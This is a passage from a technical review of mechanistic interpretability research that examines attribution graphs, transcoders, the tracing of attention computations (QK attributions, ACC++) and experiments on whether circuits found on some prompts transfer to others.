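Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests one on a small hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network computes the two XORs in its first layer and combines them in its second. The transcoder reproduces both layers perfectly using first-layer features alone, so it leaves out the step from the XORs to the answer. Its training encourages this because an active feature can write to additional layers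 with little extra penalty. Ablating the connection between the two layers breaks the original network, but a graph from this transcoder would not predict that.

For full-sized models, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares Jacobians, which describe how a layer's outputs respond to very small changes in its inputs. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP layer's. Nearly all of this agreement came from features that closely matched a single neuron. The remaining features had a cosine similarity of about 0.05 on their own, and retraining the transcoder from a different random start changed many of them.

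A similarity of 0.3 may be less bad than it looks. Olah expects even a good transcoder to score below 1, because a model may spread one feature over several neurons that also serve other features. Part of the MLP's Jacobian then reflects this overlap, which a transcoder doesn't need to copy. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also tests only very small changes, not interventions.

A model with known features gives a more direct comparison. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a transcoder reproduced the output with an error of 1%, but its features' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. A low output error therefore doesn't guarantee that the features are accurate. A sparse autoencoder reached a similarity of 0.465, so transcoders may be the better of the two tools.

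In his toy model, Olah largely removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian. This suggests such training could make transcoders more faithful, though he presents the result as preliminary.

### Telling the causes apart

A graph can mispredict the effect of an intervention for three reasons: features cross their thresholds, quantities the graph holds fixed change in the model, or the transcoder responds differently from the MLP layers. A researcher could separate these causes by making the same intervention in increasingly realistic versions of the model.

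| Cause | Prediction | Compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped thresholds | Linear formula with the active features fixed | Local model that recomputes which features are active |
| Frozen quantities | Local model with recomputed features | The same model, also recomputing attention and denominators |
| Transcoder error | Local model with all of these recomputed | Original model with nothing frozen |

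The layer-by-layer test by Ameisen and colleagues covers only part of this sequence. Their local model can activate new features, so the linear formula's fixed set of active features doesn't cause the mismatch. Attention is frozen in both models, so the remaining possible causes are the denominators and the transcoder. To separate those two, a researcher could also freeze the denominators in the original model. If the predicted changes then had the right size, the suspicion about normalization would be correct. The FLUX.1 test by Mazur and colleagues freezes nothing in the original model, so its errors combine all three causes.

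The causes can also interact. In the earlier example of a head with one input, the later feature turned off at x = 1.2 only because the attention weight had changed, so measuring either cause alone would miss most of the error.

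## Tracing experiments: why the model attended where it did

In most of their tests, Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both the original model and the graph, so those tests could not show what a graph omits by freezing attention. On some prompts, the graph omits the whole explanation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a method for recovering much of what is missing.

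### Two prompts on which freezing hides the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from features at the word "Sally" straight to the output. This edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why the last position attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad". If the last word were "Uncle", the graph's formula would use the same stored attention weights, so it would still copy "Sally" even if the model did not.

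The other prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B, and the graph has an edge from the letter "B" in the list to the output "B". If the first two years are swapped, A becomes correct, but the frozen attention still reads from the second option and the formula still favors B. The years determined where the model attended, but the graph stores the resulting attention as a constant, like the 16 that replaced x² in the small C program.

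### Attention scores as sums of feature pairs

Kamath and colleagues start from the formula for an attention score, rᵢᵀ M rⱼ, and write each residual stream vector as a sum of features. This turns the score into a sum over pairs:

score = Σₐ Σ_b qₐ · k_b · (dₐᵀ M d_b)

Here qₐ is the activation of feature a at the query position (the one attending), k_b is the activation of feature b at the key position (the one attended to), and the d's are the features' decoder vectors. Each term is called a *QK attribution*. The sum equals the attention score exactly once we add terms for constant biases and for the features' reconstruction error.

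The coefficient in parentheses comes from the trained weights, though in many models it also depends on the distance between the two tokens. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) computes these coefficients in advance for every pair of features and finds them quite sparse. The sparsity helps because a single score can involve thousands of pairs.

For "Aunt Sally", the attributions show two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the preceding "Aunt" because "first name" features on the query side match "title preceding a name" features on the key side. This marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the final "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it.

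Several feature matches can contribute independently to one attention score. When the aunt is "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" match features for "the token after 'Mary'", and features for aunts' and uncles' names match each other. The cross terms between these two pairs contribute little. An attention condition may therefore be a weighted sum of several matches, any of which could be missing on another prompt.

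On the World War II question, the important key-side features mark a correct answer and are active on the tokens of option B. They interact with a query-side bias present on every prompt and with features that indicate the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt, and more strongly when a question calls for one. Kamath and colleagues could only partly trace how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

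### Which heads carry an edge

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if that head matters for the edge in question. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a *head loading*, the part of an edge that each head carries:

loading of head h = aₛ · aₜ · (vₜᵀ V_h vₛ) · A_h

The a's are the activations of the source and target features, the v's are their decoder vectors, V_h is the head's OV matrix, and A_h is the head's attention weight between the two positions.

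Transcoder graphs make this calculation hard because an edge can skip many layers and pass through a chain of heads. If each layer has ten heads and a route can use one or none of them at each of three layers, there are 11³, or 1,331, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer.

The drawback is that the graph again includes the original MLP layers, which are nonlinear. Transcoders had made the step from feature to feature linear, whereas an edge through a real MLP layer relies on derivatives measured on the studied prompt. Kamath and colleagues warn that such attributions may be highly local to that prompt. The new graph explains attention, but its edges through MLP layers could be less reliable on other prompts than the old graph's edges. Kamath and colleagues also tried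 two other designs, which accumulated more reconstruction error.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a different compromise, in which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University keeps transcoders for the MLP layers and also replaces attention with sparse units called Lorsa. Graphs for Qwen3-1.7B show these units as nodes and list the feature pairs that contribute most to each one's attention. However, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note in *HeadVis* that Lorsa learns its own QK circuits. The causes of its attention to a position could therefore differ from those in the original heads, just as a transcoder can compute a layer's output differently from the layer itself.

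### Changing what a head attends to

To test the "Aunt Sally" explanation, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the final "Aunt", roughly 3–10% of all heads. They scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only inside those heads' QK circuits, which left the name itself available to copy. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead, so the features control where the heads read.

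When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. Freezing attention prevents this compensation. The feature-suppression tests by Ameisen and colleagues, which also froze attention, may therefore have made some interventions look more effective than they would be when the model runs normally.

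For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in some runs also added them to option A or option C. They again changed only the key side. These interventions changed the model's answer, which they take as confirmation of the mechanism.

The example closest to a program's branch is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes" when the prompt says "yellow" and "No" when it says "red". In both cases, features at "banana" feed into a judgment about the statement, but different heads carry the information. One group attends strongly when the color fits the fruit and writes features for a plausible property, while another attends strongly when the color doesn't fit and writes features for a discordant statement. Raising a "red" feature and lowering a "yellow" one on the query side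 weakened the first group's attention, strengthened the second's, and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention would include whichever connection was strong on its own prompt, but it would not show that the connection was strong because of the color.

### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain an attention score, but the head uses a weight, which softmax computes from the scores of all positions. If "Sally" has a score of 3.5 and the only other position has a score of 0, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.97. If the other position also scores 3.5, the weight on "Sally" falls to 0.5, although the attributions for "Sally" are unchanged.

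Kamath and colleagues can also calculate attributions for the competing positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A higher. Someone who studies only the connection to B, on a prompt without A, would miss the rule.

### Removing signals until the weight falls

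ACC++, a method by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, takes the competition into account. For a chosen head and pair of tokens, it looks for a small set of earlier contributions without which the head would no longer attend from one token to the other:

1. Write the residual stream at the reading position as the sum of what the token embedding and each earlier head and MLP layer contributed.
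2. Split each contribution along the directions that the head's QK matrix responds to, which a standard matrix factorization (the singular value decomposition) supplies. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate *signal*.
3. Rank the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight, including their effect on competing positions.
4. Remove the highest-ranked signals one at a time, recalculating the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold.

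A separate search does the same for signals on the key side, removing each one from every position that the head could read.

The threshold is k/n, where n is the number of tokens the head can attend to and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. Suppose n is 10 and k is 2.5, so the threshold is 0.25. The chosen position scores 4 and the other nine score 0, so the chosen position gets a weight of 0.86. Three signals contribute 2, 1.5 and 0.5 to its score and nothing to the other positions' scores.

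| Signals removed | Score | Weight | Above 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 2 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | No |

ACC++ would report the first two signals as the causes. It turns a continuous weight into a yes-or-no test of whether the weight is at least 0.25, and finds a change that reverses the outcome. The test resembles a branch condition in a program. In the example, with the other scores at 0, the weight passes the test if its score is at least about 1.10.

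The resemblance to concolic execution is only partial. A program contains its own branch conditions, whereas Franco and colleagues choose k from the typical distribution of attention weights, and a lower k produces larger graphs. The test also treats weights of 0.26 and 0.95 alike, although the head copies more than three times as much in the second case. Removing signals resembles negating a branch, but it changes vectors inside the model, and there may be no prompt that produces the same change. The search is greedy, so the removed set may not be the smallest possible.

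To build a full circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the output and applies the same test to each attention decision it reaches. This needs only one run of the model. Its circuits are much smaller on average than those of its predecessor, ACC, which used a linear substitute for softmax (see table). In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must name the person who receives something. For example, it should complete "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" with "Justin".

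| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gendered pronouns, Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |

On IOI, removing the selected signals changed the models' performance much more than removing random ones did, so the selected signals affect behavior as well as attention.

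Franco and colleagues also had one language model describe each signal and another judge the description. They count a signal as interpretable if the judge accepts its description more often on text that strongly activates the signal than on random text. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, since a description only has to do reliably better than chance, yet most signals in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, still have no usable description. ACC++ also doesn't trace through MLP layers, so it can be used to identify which MLP wrote a signal but not why.

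### One task, several circuits

Because ACC++ produces a circuit for each prompt, Franco and colleagues could test whether attention has the same causes across prompts for the same task. They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts using 15 wordings and both orders of the two names. In an ABBA prompt, the recipient's name comes first in the opening clause ("Justin and Daniel ... Daniel gave"), and in a BABA prompt it comes second.

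They treated each circuit as a set of connections, each labeled with the direction it uses, and defined the distance between two circuits as the share of their combined connections that appear in only one of them. Two circuits of 150 connections each, with 100 in common, have 200 distinct connections in total, so their distance is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5.

In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly by name order and showed no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they followed neither pattern clearly.

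In GPT-2 Small, the same head in layer 9 copies the name in both ABBA and BABA prompts, but different signals direct its attention. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the layer 9 head attends to the name with that mark. In an ABBA prompt, the name to copy comes first, and the model relies on broader cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so the evidence that the signals differ is stronger than the evidence for what they mean. A diagram that listed only heads would not show the difference in signals, and the groups of prompts became clearer when Franco and colleagues compared directions as well as components.

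Prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese gave a similar result. In mGPT, a multilingual model, most of the same heads and MLP layers were used for every language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so the model reuses its components but controls them partly with language-specific signals. Gemma-2 2B's circuits grouped by language but not by name order. In mGPT, the distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their syntactic distance (r = 0.83) and their distance in the language family tree (r = 0.88). These correlations are only suggestive because four languages make only six pairs.

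The results for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M fit the prediction that prompts cluster by the conditions they share, since prompts with different names, places and objects fell into the same clusters. But the results are not a strong test of this prediction, because ACC++ builds its circuits from causes of attention. Transfer experiments are also needed to show whether a circuit from one prompt predicts the model's behavior on another, since clustering doesn't show this.

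### From a list of causes to a condition

Both methods list the causes of an attention decision on one prompt. A condition would have to be correct on prompts that nobody has traced, and deriving one from a list of causes can fail even in simple cases.

Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". QK attributions on individual examples paired a feature for "1" with one for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. In Godefroid's terms, the suggested condition is complete for years, because it includes every year on which the head attends strongly, but it isn't sound, because it also includes the 13 years from 1987 to 1999, on which the head doesn't.

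They also returned to a head that selects the answer in multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. The head also responded to sentiment labels and to speakers in a dialogue, using entirely different features each time. A condition based on "correct answer" features might work well for multiple-choice questions but would miss most of what this head does.

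Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) come closest to a testable condition in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained features on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 Small and used the QK and OV weights to write rules for when a feature should be active. Under one rule, a feature should be active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier. They scored the rules on examples not used to select them. Precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) measures how close a rule is to being sound, and recall (the share of active cases that the rule finds) measures how close it is to being complete.

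About 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well, though scores were lower in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it used positive examples with the highest activations and negative examples with no activation, leaving out borderline cases.

Competition for attention mattered here too. One feature responds to "com" at the end of a web address, after "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature's response. Across the features that Friedman and colleagues examined, 5 to 25% of the examples that matched a rule also contained such a distractor. A sound rule therefore has to state which tokens must be absent, and attributions from a prompt without those tokens can't identify them.

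A list from one prompt can also include causes that are present on every prompt. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) compared IOI prompts with similar ones in which no name repeats. In GPT-2 Small, components in the first layer received a lot of credit on both kinds of prompt, while components that earlier experiments had shown to matter for the task often lost theirs without the repetition. To tell these two kinds of cause apart, a researcher needs at least one prompt on which the test fails.

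Controlled variation can produce a condition that predicts a head's attention on new prompts. Luger and colleagues noticed a head that seemed to attend from a place to something that did not belong with it. They wrote 185 sentences claiming that five cities are all in one country, with one foreign city in each sentence. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other city. But many of the head's examples in ordinary text did not clearly fit this condition.

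For the World War II question, a usable condition might be that the "correct answer" features raise one option's score above every other option's by a stated margin. A researcher could write new questions, change the position of the correct answer, add a nearly correct option, and compare the option the condition predicts with the one the heads read from. Each check would take one run of the model. None of these papers adds such a condition to an attribution graph and measures whether the graph predicts new prompts better, so the prediction that recovering attention conditions improves coverage remains untested.

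## Transfer experiments: whether an explanation found on some prompts holds on others

In most experiments on transfer between prompts, researchers test circuits they found with patching or gradients. These experiments don't test frozen attribution graphs, so they provide only indirect evidence for the comparison with concolic execution.

In these experiments, a circuit is usually a set of connections between a model's attention heads and MLP layers. To find one, researchers pair each prompt with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer, for example by swapping the two names in an IOI sentence. They then patch each connection, replacing its value with the one from the counterfactual run, and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods can estimate all these effects at once. The connections with the largest effects, usually averaged over hundreds of prompts, form the circuit.

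To test the circuit, researchers let its connections work normally and give all the others their counterfactual values. A common score is

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term is a score for how strongly the model favors the correct answer over the counterfactual one, and the baseline is the score when every connection carries its counterfactual value. If the full model scores 5, the baseline −3 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

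A circuit is a weaker claim than a frozen graph because it specifies only which connections matter, and its heads recompute their attention on every new prompt. If the first two years in the World War II question are swapped, a circuit containing the heads that attend to the correct option could switch its answer to A, while the frozen graph would still favor B. So a circuit may transfer to a prompt where the corresponding frozen graph fails. If a circuit fails because it lacks connections required for the new prompt, a graph pruned to the same connections would probably fail too.

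### Variants of the same task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model has to identify which object is in a given box. For example, it should complete "The ring is in box A and the coin is in box B. Box A contains the" with "ring". The variants changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, but not the rule for finding the answer.

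For each variant of a task, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain. The models were GPT-2 Small and two newer ones with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the table, overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them.

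| Outcome | Pairs of variants | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs. Overlap is a poor predictor of which pairs these were, since it is almost the same in pairs with two-way transfer as in pairs with one-way transfer.

The largest losses came from changing which object in the list the question asked about, which seems a trivial change. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened gradually as the positions moved apart. Sequence completion was much more stable, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions.

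One-way transfer can mean that one mechanism includes the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, a circuit for sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two did not handle sums of three. One-way transfer can also mean that two different mechanisms partly overlap, and the transfer scores don't distinguish these cases.

### A faithful circuit can mix mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also looked for a single circuit on a dataset that mixed two tasks in equal parts. The table gives the faithfulness of three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B.

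| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding fail on each other's prompts, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. The search merged the two mechanisms into one mixed circuit, which does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% also appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

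The mixed circuit resembles a list of every line of code that ran in either of two tests. It has all the code needed for both runs, but it doesn't show which lines ran in which test or what condition separates the two runs. High faithfulness across varied prompts is therefore not evidence that the model handles them all the same way.

To avoid merging mechanisms, Rai and colleagues sort the prompts into groups before they look for circuits:

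1. Score the importance of every connection on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total importance.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Find a separate circuit for each group, using any existing method.

When Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from different tasks, their method produced groups that each contained prompts from only one task. Separating variants of a single task was harder. In four of the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit had transferred, the new groups produced circuits that clearly worked on different variants. Random groups did so in only two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it detects large differences but not subtle ones. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses that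 still need testing.

### Circuits that differ but do the same work

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target, which requires the same rule for rare and common words. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three samples of prompts for each of five conditions (four bands of word frequency and a control).

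The circuits looked specialized when compared by their connections. In all five models, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, though in the largest model the overlaps were close, at 0.385 and 0.366. Circuits for rare words were also larger in every model except the smallest.

To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. The added connections improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In the largest model, the connections present in all five recovered only 14%.

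Even within one frequency band, circuits from different samples sometimes shared as few as 21% of their connections, yet they worked about equally well on each other's prompts. Redundancy can explain how such different circuits perform similarly. Suppose two connections, P and Q, carry the same information and either one is enough. The search tests connections one at a time and removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output. If it removes P, it then has to keep Q, but slightly different prompts could have made it remove Q and keep P.

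In another experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into the model's run on another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

Transfer between bands was imperfect, though. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits for more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. By Rai and colleagues' criterion, a gap this large might count as one-way transfer, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

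### Testing connections instead of components

Whether researchers see a difference between circuits can depend on how strictly they test them. Suppose head A sends its output to heads B, C and D, and a circuit includes only the connection from A to B. In *edge-level* evaluation, B receives A's real output, while C and D receive the counterfactual one. In *source-level* evaluation, all three receive the real output because A belongs to the circuit.

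Source-level evaluation therefore tests a larger circuit than the one the researchers report. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, for the connections common to all five conditions, this method raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Increases that large can make circuits with important parts missing look complete and can hide differences between circuits. They base their conclusion that frequency bands share a mechanism on the stricter edge-level test.

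To check that the method could detect poor transfer, they also trained small transformers to use two known mechanisms, with a cue token at the start of each prompt indicating which one to use. Under one cue, the model had to copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the final token. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a table memorized during training. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could therefore have different correct answers.

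Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged only the copying, and removing the MLP layers there damaged only the lookup. The researchers compared circuits in these six. Circuits for the same cue overlapped by 0.79 and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different cues overlapped by 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and connections specific to one cue gave no benefit under the other.

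The cue works much like a branch condition in a program, since changing one token sends the computation down another route. The tests detected this change, so their failure to find one between common and rare words is some evidence that both take the same route. The tests compare only components, though, so the model could still treat rare words differently through individual features. A smaller replication on matching verbs to their subjects also found circuits that differed in structure but transferred broadly.

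### How the choice of unit changes the answer

An attribution graph uses features, which are much smaller units than heads and layers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of units of different sizes, across six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They defined a prompt's circuit as the 10% of units most important for that prompt, and a task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of its prompts' circuits. *Reuse* is the percentage of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit.

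They also measured how specific each circuit was to its task. They ablated a task's own circuit, then the circuits of other tasks, and compared the losses in accuracy.

| Unit | Median reuse | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

High reuse of whole components is weak evidence for a shared mechanism because the same components recur on every task. In the two Gemma models, the component circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP layers. Finding such a layer in the circuits of two prompts shows little more than that most tasks require it. Neurons are specific to a task, but prompts for the same task share few of them.

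An appendix reports the same experiment with features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2-2B. Reuse averaged 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, but was at least 91% for components on every task. Features were about as task-specific as neurons. This evidence comes from one model and doesn't include transcoders, but it suggests that two attribution graphs for the same task could have few features in common.

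The IOI result shows one reason for this. Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the prompts, and the model's accuracy stayed at 100%. Removing the features that mattered most on each prompt made the correct name far less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the right name vary from prompt to prompt.

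The circuit found also depends on the method used to find it. Most of the results above use EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps between the counterfactual prompt and the original. Li and Subramani also tried relevance patching (RelP), which freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators when it computes gradients, as an attribution graph does. Component circuits from the two methods overlapped by 0.23 for the same task, whereas two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

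RelP differs from EAP-IG in other ways, so freezing may not be the main cause of the disagreement. But changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does, so a comparison between prompts is meaningful only if the same method produced both explanations.

### Wording, number length and language

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits' connections. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates split into two sets, with substantial circuit overlap within each set but hardly any between them. Circuits also grouped by template on IOI, on a number-comparison task, and in Pythia-160M.

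They argue that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Training models to have few nonzero weights didn't clearly solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

Low overlap alone doesn't show that the templates use different mechanisms, as the experiments on word frequency demonstrate. However, Wu and colleagues report one case in which a circuit had the wrong effect on another prompt. Patching it should have made plural verbs more likely, but the model favored singular ones. More tests of this kind would show how often a change of template changes what a circuit does.

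A task can also be varied by changing the length of the numbers. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by how many digits each number had. For each type, he ranked the importance of every connection in Gemma-2-2B, then linked types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. This gave about five families, including one for numbers of equal length and one for problems with the longer number second.

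These families matched differences in behavior. Swapping the longer and shorter numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even though the order doesn't affect the sum. But the number of families depends heavily on the chosen correlation. At 0.4, all 64 types belong to one family, and if the rankings have to be identical, each type is its own family. Sun also acknowledges that distinct circuits may carry out the same procedure.

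de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same problems in numerals and in words. They defined each circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most and compared the circuits for words with the one for numerals.

| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|
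| Numerals | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in the English circuit also belong to the numeral circuit, whereas random selection would give about 1%. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58). The correlation for Italian was not statistically significant.

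How much the numeral circuit contributed to an answer also helped predict which individual problems a model would get right. The model almost always failed when the circuit contributed little, while a large contribution made success more likely but far from certain. In Godefroid's terms, use of the circuit is close to a complete condition for a correct answer, because nearly every success satisfies it, but it isn't sound, because many failures satisfy it too. De Varda and colleagues note that they measured only which neurons the formats share, not what those neurons compute.

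### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies changed different things about the prompts, used units of different sizes, and applied different tests of similarity.

| Study | What varied | Unit | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | Wording, complexity, subject matter | Connections between components | Faithfulness on another variant |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Connections between components | Accuracy on other frequency bands |
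| Li and Subramani | Individual prompts and whole tasks | Components, neurons, features | Reuse and damage from ablation |
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence template | Connections between components | Overlap |
| Sun | Number of digits | Connections between components | Correlation of importance rankings |
| de Varda and colleagues | Numerals or words | MLP neurons | Prediction of correct answers |

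Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the steps of a copying task, so the same attention heads can find the earlier match and copy whatever followed it. Asking about the eighth object in a list instead of the first may change how the model finds the answer, even though people would describe the rule in the same way. This may explain why circuits transferred well to rare words but badly to questions about the eighth object.

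The choice of unit also explains part of the disagreement. Two prompts may share nearly all their important components but almost none of their important neurons, so they look similar or different depending on which the researcher counts. Neither count shows whether the mechanism found on one prompt would work on the other.

A researcher has to test a circuit on a new prompt to learn whether it holds there, and even this test can mislead when applied to one prompt at a time. Wu and colleagues found that faithfulness scores can be extreme when the full model barely distinguishes the correct answer from the alternative. If the full model's effect is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.5, faithfulness is the ratio, 5, which looks like a serious failure even though the effects differ by only 0.4. Reporting the difference as well as the ratio helps.

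### Three predictions compared with the evidence

The comparison with concolic execution predicts that an explanation from one run covers a limited range of inputs. The results for circuits support this, since at least one direction of transfer failed in 93 of the 136 pairs that Rai and colleagues tested. A frozen graph should cover a narrower range than a circuit, because it keeps the attention patterns from its original prompt, while a circuit would recompute them. But none of these studies measured a frozen graph's error on a new prompt, so they don't test the stronger prediction that the graph is exact only on its own prompt.

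Another prediction was that prompts would cluster by shared conditions rather than by topic. There is good evidence for clusters. Circuits grouped by sentence template and number length, and ACC++ found similar groups from the causes of attention. Entity binding also fits the prediction, since its prompts share a topic but differ in which position the model has to find. However, evidence that attention conditions define the groups is missing. A researcher could test this by grouping prompts by the position each important head reads from most, then checking whether circuits transfer better within these groups than between them.

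The prediction that different structures can compute the same function has the strongest support. Hadad and colleagues gave an example with six nodes, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same thing in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their experiments don't show how much of the variety comes from redundant routes in the model and how much from the search keeping connections that make little difference.

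### What should count as the same path

Inputs with different values can follow the same path through a program, because the path depends only on the outcomes of the program's conditional tests. In a language model, the values themselves help determine which features are active. Replacing "Justin" with "Jack" in a prompt turns some features off and others on, as though a program had a separate branch for every name.

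If two prompts counted as following the same path only when exactly the same features were active on both, nearly every prompt would have its own path. The low reuse of features across IOI prompts suggests this. Gopinath and colleagues also found that rules based on full activation patterns cover very few images, which points the same way. This definition would separate prompts that the model handles in the same way.

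Under a looser definition, an explanation holds on another prompt if the same heads connect tokens with the same roles, for the same kind of reason. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a head at the last word reads from a name that followed a matching title. If the prompt were about Uncle Bob, the features for the name and title would change, but the relation between the two positions could stay the same. A program can express this with a single equality test, which succeeds whether both titles are "Aunt" or both are "Uncle".

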